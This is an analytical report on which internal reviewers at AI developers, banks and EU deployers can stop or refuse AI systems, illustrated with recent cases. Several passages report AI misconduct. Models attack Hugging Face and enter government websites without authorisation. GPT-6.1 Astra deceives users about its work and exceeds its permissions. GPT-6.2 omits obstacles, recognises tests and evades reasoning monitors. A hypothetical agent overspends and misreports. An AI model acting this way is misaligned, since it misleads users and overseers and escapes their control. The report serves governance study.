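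A rule that requires a company to pause helps a safety reviewer much more than one that only permits it. Suppose tests suggest that a model could help build a biological weapon and the safeguards need another two months. If the rule requires a pause, the reviewer only has to show that the safeguards aren't ready, and anyone who wants to continue has to break the rule or change it in public. If a pause is optional, the reviewer has to persuade executives that the safeguards are worth a two-month delay. The executives can still make the right decision, but they don't have to explain a decision to continue.

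The Trust gained some influence in the same period. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, it can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewers and brief it regularly. These changes give the Trust better information, which is one of the weak points of OpenAI's SSC, but they don't by themselves let the Trust stop a release.

Anthropic changes these rules often, listing eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last four months of that period. Some changes tightened the rules, but others made them easier to meet. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stricter security standard had to withstand.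 Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also depends increasingly on judgement, which makes it more important who decides. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

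### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that include less detail about authority. Google DeepMind's February framework named several internal councils that could approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous threshold. It also required a governance body to accept the safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, before general release. This resembles required sign-off, but Google DeepMind did not publish who sat on the councils or who could overrule them.

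Meta's framework, also from February 2025, barred the company from releasing a high-risk model and required it to stop developing a critical-risk one. It named no independent reviewer who could enforce either rule against Meta's executives. In August 2025, xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers but did not say they could block a release.

| Reviewer | Place on the ladder | Who can release the model anyway |
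|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Mandatory consultation, which leadership can skip | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI's SSC | Veto that the chief executive can't override | Nobody in management |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2.2 | Required sign-off | Management, if the board changes the policy |
| Google DeepMind's councils, under the February 2025 framework | Apparently required sign-off | Not published |
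| xAI's risk owners, under the August 2025 framework | No stated power over releases | Not published |

### Why executives keep the last word

OpenAI's remark about filibusters contains one argument for executive control, which is that a committee shouldn't be able to block a decision by failing to make one. If a released model turns out to help people make weapons, the company may need to replace it within hours, and a slow committee would hold up the corrected version. But this is a reason to give the committee a deadline, and OpenAI doesn't need a general right to decide without the committee to do that. It already has a fast track for urgent reports to the SAG, and it could send any case the SAG hadn't settled within five days to the SSC.

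A better argument is that executives have to consider what competitors will do. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. Determined criminals will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent less harm than before. OpenAI could then accept safeguards that stop 80% if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase.

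This reasoning can be correct, but it's easy to abuse. The executives who judge the rival's safeguards also benefit from an earlier release, and if several developers reason this way, each could lower its standards in response to the others. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because OpenAI's minimum standard falls when the rival's does.

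Critics want the final decision on a release to rest with people who have no financial interest in it. For this reason, *Not For Private Gain* calls the duty to ignore stockholders' interests the most important of the 20 concessions. But the duty is hard to enforce, because an executive can nearly always find a safety argument for a profitable release, such as the need to stay ahead of less careful companies. Giving people other than the executive the power to halt a release is more useful, because they can use it without proving what the executive was thinking.

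Reviewers also need to know that they can object safely. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, told the SSC and the SAG that well-defined internal procedures are themselves a safety mechanism.

### Powers over training and internal use

A veto over releases cannot prevent harm that a model causes before release. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so nobody needed permission to release them. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

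OpenAI's framework concentrates on release. At the High level, the company must protect a model from theft during development, but most other safeguards are required only before public release. If a model reaches the High level in cyber ability, the company must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. Only the Critical level requires full safeguards throughout development. The SSC oversees both development and deployment, but the only specific stopping power in the published descriptions is halting releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws, also applies mainly to models it has released.

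Since August 2026, OpenAI staff have had a more direct way to stop activity during training. They must pause anything they can't clear within 30 minutes of a serious alert. OpenAI aims to raise alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying, so a pause should come within about an hour. In their weekend attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models took more than 17,000 actions, or about 350 an hour if the attack lasted 48 hours. A system that worked as planned might therefore have let through several hundred actions before a pause. In fact, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

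This is a real power to stop work, since the activity pauses without a decision by the chief executive. But pausing one suspicious task for an afternoon is much easier than cancelling a training run that has already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The person who decides when to restart the activity may also have more influence than the people who paused it.

Overrides during training are also harder for outsiders to detect. Customers and regulators can at least examine a model that a company releases against its reviewers' advice, but outsiders may not know that a disputed training run exists. Legal penalties and public criticism therefore do less to protect a reviewer who objects during training.

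OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. The documents would give reviewers evidence long before a release decision, but they would stop a run only if someone outside the team training the model had the right to reject them.

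## What AI developers did when internal reviewers raised concerns

AI developers rarely publish internal reviewers' objections, so the known cases come mostly from court testimony, leaked documents, former employees and company announcements. Each of these sources is biased. People who have sued or resigned tend to describe objections that failed, while companies prefer to announce the ones they accepted.

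### Launches that went ahead

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the model. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, described the episode at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell didn't think the model was very risky, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

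The board was supposed to approve the tests first, which puts its review at the sign-off level. But Microsoft controlled the search engine, so its staff could start the tests without that approval. In 2024, Microsoft told The New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4, then corrected itself and confirmed that some had, without the board's prior review. It remains unclear who started them or whether that person knew about the rule.

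Musk's lawyers made a more serious accusation, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that they asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume this was true. He answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer isn't evidence that Altman did what they alleged. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. Musk planned to appeal.

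An update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

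The testers could only advise, and they had only an impression to weigh against the product team's numbers. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle Columbia's wing had a similar problem, because they had to prove the danger without photographs. OpenAI admitted that it had made the wrong decision but didn't say who made it. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good.

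Meta's internal reviewers approved chatbot standards that allowed romantic conversations with children, Reuters reported in August 2025. The reviewers included legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist, and the document ran to more than 200 pages. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages allowing such conversations were mistaken and contradicted the company's policies. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them.

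Several departments signed the document without anyone having to overrule a reviewer. They either missed its most damaging passages, as Stone's account implies, or read and accepted them.

In January 2026, Reuters reported that court filings in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta quoted warnings from the company's child-safety leaders about romantic chatbots. The state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had let minors use AI companions despite such warnings. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively.

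Google has both heeded and rejected warnings about chatbots. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly refused to release an early chatbot that two of the company's researchers were pushing for, at least once because, they said, it didn't meet company standards for safety and fairness. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, four months later. According to Bloomberg, reviewers had written that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm, but the head of their team overruled them. She said that she had reported the risks to senior leaders, and that they chose a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

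The biggest difference between Google's decisions about Bard and the earlier chatbot was probably how much Google stood to lose by waiting. Before ChatGPT, it lost little by listening to its reviewers. Bard may also have been safer, and Google did label it an experiment.

### Delays and restricted releases

The clearest evidence of reviewers delaying a release comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony from 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that it had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also caused delays.

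Those questions may be a better sign of power than the formal requests. A committee that can withhold its final review can insist on seeing the test results first, much like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's footnote who approves nothing without proof. The company then has to produce the data or wait, even if the committee can't persuade it that the model is dangerous.

In the quoted testimony, Kolter didn't identify the two models, explain what worried the committee, or say how long the delays lasted. Without the number of models the committee reviewed, nobody can calculate the share it formally delayed. Two delays would be 20% of ten models but 4% of fifty. Kolter was also describing his own committee, at a trial about OpenAI's conduct.

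His remark that the company had not pushed back is evidence of the committee's authority only if OpenAI's executives wanted to release the models and accepted that they couldn't. They may equally have agreed with the committee, or needed the extra weeks for other work.

OpenAI has also announced delays without mentioning any reviewer. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers, for more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back." The delay had no end date, but OpenAI released the model less than a month later.

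In 2022 Anthropic kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched a Claude chatbot only in 2023, when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. In 2026 it restricted access to a model called Mythos. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this decision with OpenAI's phased release of GPT-6 Astra that September. A restricted release can be a useful compromise, because a company can first give a model that finds software flaws to the people who repair them. But neither Anthropic decision came with a public account of an internal reviewer who objected. The decisions are therefore evidence of caution among the company's leaders, and don't show what would happen if those leaders and the safety staff disagreed.

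### The pauses in training

OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models twice in late summer 2026. It first did so on 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

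Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to stop could cite the safety framework's rule on Critical models, though the rule was incomplete. The company released Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown.

The next pause came later that month, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. The company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

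Both pauses followed security failures that had publicly embarrassed OpenAI. Staff may have pressed for the pauses, or executives may have acted without being asked, to limit the damage. The July attack on Hugging Face had already shown that employees can notice warning signs for weeks without the warning reaching someone who will stop the work.

Anthropic took the opposite position in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue at the same speed. Its reviewers may have had no serious concern, or they may have had one and lost the argument. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because a company that continues has nothing to announce.

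### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways:

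- It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done.
- It was more likely to exceed its permission. It would press on without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

An AI agent that exceeds its permissions is worse if it is also deceptive. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting room for less than $500, and every room costs more. The agent might charge $650 to a saved card. If it then reported that the booking was within budget, the user would have no reason to check.

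Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's scores or the scores it needed to pass. The company also hasn't said publicly who made the final decision, what its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended, or whether the SSC was involved. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he designated. Jain's prominence suggests that her opinion mattered, but she may have announced the decision without making it.

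These two faults fall outside the three capabilities that OpenAI's framework covers, so the framework probably did not require the company to cancel anything. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let deception block a launch, and that promise applies more directly. If it guided the decision, the researchers had more support in 2026 than the uneasy testers had in 2025. The researchers also had test results that identified the problem.

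Outside experts mostly welcomed the cancellation but wanted to know more about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that people need a way to find out how companies make such decisions, and that the decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

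The decision had a commercial cost. It came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson expected cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

OpenAI gave up less than the word "scrapped" implies. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called the decision a delay, and OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so if GPT-6.1 had come out in October as planned, customers would have had it for 17 to 47 days before its successor. The cancellation didn't stop the rest of that generation, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a model called GPT-6.1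 Terra.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra compared

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

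Failing to mention a known obstacle resembles the dishonesty that Jain gave as a reason for cancelling GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have found the problem much milder in GPT-6.2. But its main safety findings, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, the last Astra model OpenAI had released, and leave out GPT-6.1. Without figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell how much the model had improved or whether OpenAI had relaxed its standard.

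GPT-6 Astra also sets a low standard for comparison. Jackson describes a study that the UK's AI Security Institute published on the day of the cancellation. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did, and it created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

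OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good results from such a model are less reassuring, because it may behave better when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, argues that similar scores for the two models therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because the scores may not reflect how the model behaves outside tests.

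OpenAI changed the model before release in response to a reviewer. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with some of OpenAI's separate filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of dangerous biological material. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected model refused every request in that test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused such requests throughout, so the fault had not left the finished product exposed.

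SecureBio had no veto and didn't need one, because the correction took about a week and OpenAI could still release the model that month. A fault that needed three months of retraining would have been a much harder test of SecureBio's influence.

### What staff say about the pressure to launch

Five days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, news broke that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on its safety team, had resigned because he thought the company was still too careless. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his essay in The Atlantic, which describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". Robinson wants AI developers to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear plants do, so that one mistake can't cause a disaster.

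OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Both accounts could be true, because a company can cancel one bad release and still leave too little time to examine the others. The quoted parts of Robinson's essay criticise the company's pace and care in general but don't describe a particular objection that managers overruled, so they provide little evidence of how OpenAI settles disputes.

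*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a letter that it was hard to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Hitzig's complaint concerned a business decision, and Sharma's letter was too general to show whether Anthropic had ignored a specific warning.

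Natasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit's structure could resist pressure from investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. According to Piedmont Exedra, she and other directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The board used the strongest formal power in the organisation that month when it dismissed Altman, the chief executive. But the directors couldn't sustain the decision, and the board soon reinstated him and McCauley resigned.

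OpenAI has since replaced the board McCauley was describing. Campbell was called as a witness by Musk's lawyers. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, which Musk founded.

### Does an accepted objection show authority?

The cases differ in how much power the reviewers had and in how much outsiders know about the decision.

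| When | What was at stake | Reviewers' power | What happened | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 test in India | A joint board was meant to approve first | Microsoft started without it | Who authorised the test |
| March 2023 | Google's Bard | Staff could assess the risks | Their manager overruled them, and senior leaders launched it | How serious the listed risks were |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Testers could advise | OpenAI released it, then withdrew it | Who decided |
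| August 2025 | Meta's chatbot rules | Several departments signed off | Meta withdrew passages after Reuters asked | Whether reviewers noticed them |
| By May 2026 | Two unnamed OpenAI models | The SSC could halt a release | OpenAI delayed both | Which models, why and for how long |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI's training runs | A rule covered Critical models | OpenAI paused some work twice | Who asked for the pauses |
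| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers could advise, and the SSC could halt a release | OpenAI cancelled it | Who decided, and what the SAG recommended |

GPT-6.1 is the most prominent success on this list, and it can reasonably be counted as evidence that internal reviewers have authority. If Altman cancels whenever Jain's staff report a serious fault, the staff have real authority even though he signs the decision.

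But one cancellation can't distinguish executives who defer to safety staff from executives who happened to agree with them. Suppose an observer starts by thinking that both are equally likely at OpenAI. Deferential executives would cancel a model like this 90% of the time. Executives who follow their own commercial judgement might cancel it 60% of the time in a month like September 2026, because another scandal could cost them more than a delay. After the cancellation, the observer should put the chance of deference at

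$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

The probability has risen only from 50% to 60%. In a quiet month, when commercially minded executives might cancel such a model only 10% of the time, a cancellation would raise the probability to 90%.

These percentages are invented, but September was certainly eventful. OpenAI had just paused its training and was facing questions about agents on government websites, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Even a chief executive who ignored safety advice the rest of the year would have found it awkward to release a model that OpenAI's own researchers had found deceptive.

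OpenAI did, however, give up a planned launch at a commercial cost, while rivals were free to release theirs, and executives evidently didn't bury the bad news they got from safety staff. At the least, the researchers had real influence over this decision. Whether they had authority depends on what would have happened if Altman had wanted to launch anyway, and the public evidence doesn't include a case where he did.

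Announcements like this one are also a biased sample, in the opposite direction from disaster inquiries. Suppose safety staff object to 20 releases, and executives cancel five and go ahead with the other 15. If the company announces two of the cancellations and none of the overrides, the public sees two objections, both accepted. The public may learn of an override only if the model later causes harm or somebody leaks the file.

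A dated record of disagreements would be much better evidence. For GPT-6.1, it would include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the executives' first reaction and the name of the person who decided. Part of this record should exist, because OpenAI already promises to document the group's recommendations and reasoning. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the Safety and Security Committee has delayed or halted releases. The most informative entry would show the committee stopping the release of a model that the chief executive wanted to release.

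## Who can refuse an AI system in companies that buy and use it

Most companies that use AI decide where to use a system, rather than whether to release a model. A bank, hospital or employer usually buys the system from a supplier or builds a small one for itself. European law calls such an organisation a deployer. Its staff can refuse a supplier's system by not buying it, but only if the company consults them before it signs the contract. Even then, the supplier can change the system afterwards.

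Banks have unusually detailed rules about who can refuse an AI system, at least for models that estimate things like a borrower's chance of default. In many other companies, "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" staff check systems for unfairness, privacy problems and other harms. Much of the research on these staff covers technology companies that put AI into their own products, so it is only indirect evidence about a hospital or a supermarket chain.

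### From volunteers to professional staff

In late 2019, responsible AI work often depended on volunteers. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who did this work at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked alone, and eleven did it outside their official jobs. Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or new rules. Some staff had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

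Rakova and colleagues then held a workshop in which 13 groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto building an AI system. Nobody could overrule the veto. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, so the idea may not have been common among the staff the researchers interviewed.

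Giving many people a veto would also block good systems. If ten people could each stop a project, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound one, about 40% of sound projects would be stopped. A company could avoid most of these mistakes by giving the veto to one committee and letting everyone else bring objections to it.

The staff in a later study had no veto and relied on persuasion. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help product teams "make a better product". Another interviewee found out who had influence in a team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. These relationships took time to build, and frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses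 in three months, broke them up.

Persuasion can give staff authority without formal power, but it works best on people already willing to listen. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed, so the teams that most needed a review may have been the least likely to get one. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because problems "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

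In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer examined whether more formal procedures helped. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics, or recently had, at eight technology companies. These people had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. An ethics team could add a fairness score to the company's testing software without delaying anyone, but the product team decided whether to act on a bad score. One scientist recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

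That scientist's company had clear AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure. Such procedures did give ethics staff more power in negotiations. At the companies that had them, specific people reviewed a product's documents at several checkpoints, and the product team had to make essential changes before release but could leave less urgent ones for a later version.

Many of the interviewees didn't want the final say. They thought their job was to provide good analysis, which product managers should weigh against cost and usefulness. If a company gave these staff a veto, they might seldom use it. Ahlawat and colleagues also found that the staff won arguments mainly by pointing to regulation, product quality or a public crisis, so concerns unrelated to these rarely got attention.

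### What 161 studies found

Companies have since made this work more professional, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025, all of which included people who worked on AI in industry. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched research databases and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They read all the papers without using generative AI and grouped the findings into themes.

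Before about 2023, fairness testing usually happened because an individual was worried or after a public scandal. More recent studies describe regular testing procedures and dedicated jobs, such as AI ethics specialist and responsible AI engineer. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Others have set up AI oversight boards, and leading firms check systems against risk thresholds before using them.

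Support from the rest of the company has lagged. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff said that teams had too few people and that product managers set deadlines that left time only for superficial tests. Leaders often resisted safeguards that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies finding time for the work.

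A few of the studies looked at finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it. Sociologists found the same decoupling of policy from practice in equal employment offices. But staff in many studies said that regulation, including rules not yet in effect, was one of their best arguments for more money and people.

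The review is good evidence that these complaints are common, but it can't show how often a refusal stands. About two-thirds of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Frustrated staff may be more willing to talk to researchers, and the 120 papers don't each cover a different company. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from findings of progress, but their conclusions about company support are unfavorable.

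### Effective challenge to a credit model

American bank supervisors have long asked for more than persuasion. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a good one. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7. Its central idea is effective challenge, which depends on three conditions:

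- Incentives. The people who challenge a model should be separate from those who build it, and their pay and the bank's culture should encourage them to find faults.
- Competence. They need enough technical skill to analyse the model themselves.
- Influence. They need explicit authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers, so that somebody corrects the faults they find.

In an invented example of how the three work together, a bank wants to approve personal loans automatically. It earns $400 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 6.25%.

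1. The lending team trains a model on loans from 2020 to 2022 and predicts that 3% of approved borrowers will default. On 20,000 loans a year, the bank would earn about $4.2 million.
2. A validator in the separate risk department examines the data. She points out that interest rates were low for most of that period, which made loans easier to repay.
3. She runs the model on more recent applications and picks out 2,000 loans that it would have approved. Customers defaulted on 140 of them, or 7%. At that rate the bank would lose about $1 million a year.
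4. She refuses to approve the model. The head of lending appeals to the chief risk officer, who upholds her refusal.
5. The lending team retrains the model on recent loans. The new version approves only 15,000 loans a year, but 4% of borrowers default and the bank earns about $2.2 million.

The challenge fails if any one of the conditions is missing:

| Missing condition | What happens | What the bank's files contain |
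|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The validator's bonus depends on the number of new loans, so she tests only the older ones and reports 3% | An approval |
| Competence | She can't run the model herself and accepts the lending team's figures | An approval |
| Influence | She reports 7%, and the head of lending launches the model anyway | A warning that nobody acted on |

An auditor who read only the files would notice if the validator lacked influence, but not if she lacked incentives or competence. The auditor would have to check how the bank pays her to assess her incentives, and repeat her tests to assess her competence. Credit Suisse had this kind of incentive problem when it let a salesman monitor Archegos.

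### What changed for banks in 2026

On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance gives a validator less to cite in an argument than the 2011 guidance did. The 2011 guidance told banks to reject a model whose faults were too severe to fix, and to give control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. The new text describes good practice more loosely, and its section on roles has no equivalent statement about authority. It also says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the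 law.

A bank can also use a model before its validation is finished, for example to meet an urgent business need. The bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. In the invented case, the bank would make 5,000 loans in three months of unrestricted lending and lose about $240,000. A limit of 500 loans would reduce the loss to about $24,000. The limit is important because the head of lending will nearly always think the need is urgent.

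The biggest gap in the guidance is generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors left out because they consider them too new and fast-changing. The guidance applies when a bank uses a statistical model to estimate a borrower's chance of default, but not when it uses a chatbot to read the application and recommend a decision, even though the customer may get the same loan. Under the guidance, banks should rely on their own risk management and governance for anything it leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are still subject to the general expectations that apply to banks.

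Supervisors have since started to fill the gap. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, announced a planned request for information on how banks use AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine inspections. In September, the state agencies that supervise about 79% of American banks received a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). By October, federal and other regulators were increasing their scrutiny of AI further, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026).

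A later framework for national bank examiners (OCC, 2026) covers AI agents and uses such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. It has sections on human control, suppliers and independent challenge. A validator who objects to a chatbot can cite the framework. An examiner's questions can also prompt a bank to find out who could refuse such a system, even if no rule names that person.

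### The person who oversees an AI system in Europe

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require companies that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These systems include many that employers use to choose staff and lenders use to assess borrowers. Companies will also have to monitor the systems. If a company has reason to think that a system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it will have to stop using it and tell the supplier.

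A retailer might use AI to rank job applicants and have a recruiter check the rankings. If the recruiter must check 480 in an eight-hour day, she has one minute for each, which is too little time to check it properly. If she needs her manager's permission to interview anyone the system ranked low, she lacks the authority to overrule it. In either case she will probably accept most of the rankings, and the retailer can still claim that a human made the decision.

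Article 26 covers how a deployer uses a system and doesn't give the recruiter a veto over buying one. It is also vague about what authority she must have. A related article requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that an overseer can ignore or reverse a result, or stop the system. But the retailer could still let the recruiter reverse individual rankings while allowing only the head of personnel to switch the system off. Article 26 also doesn't stop the retailer from moving her to another job if she reverses too many rankings, whereas the GDPR forbids dismissing data protection officers for doing their work.

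These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days beforehand. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amending law to 27 July and lists employment and credit assessment among the uses it affects. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the part of the Act that contains Article 26. High-risk AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as some medical devices, has until 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes affect deployers as well as developers.

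For now, a European recruiter who wants more time or authority can cite only a future duty. That may still help, since many of the studies in the review by Deng and colleagues found that staff used coming regulation to win support inside their companies. But a 16-month delay weakens the argument, because a finance director can put the cost off until next year's budget.

### Approval committees and unapproved tools

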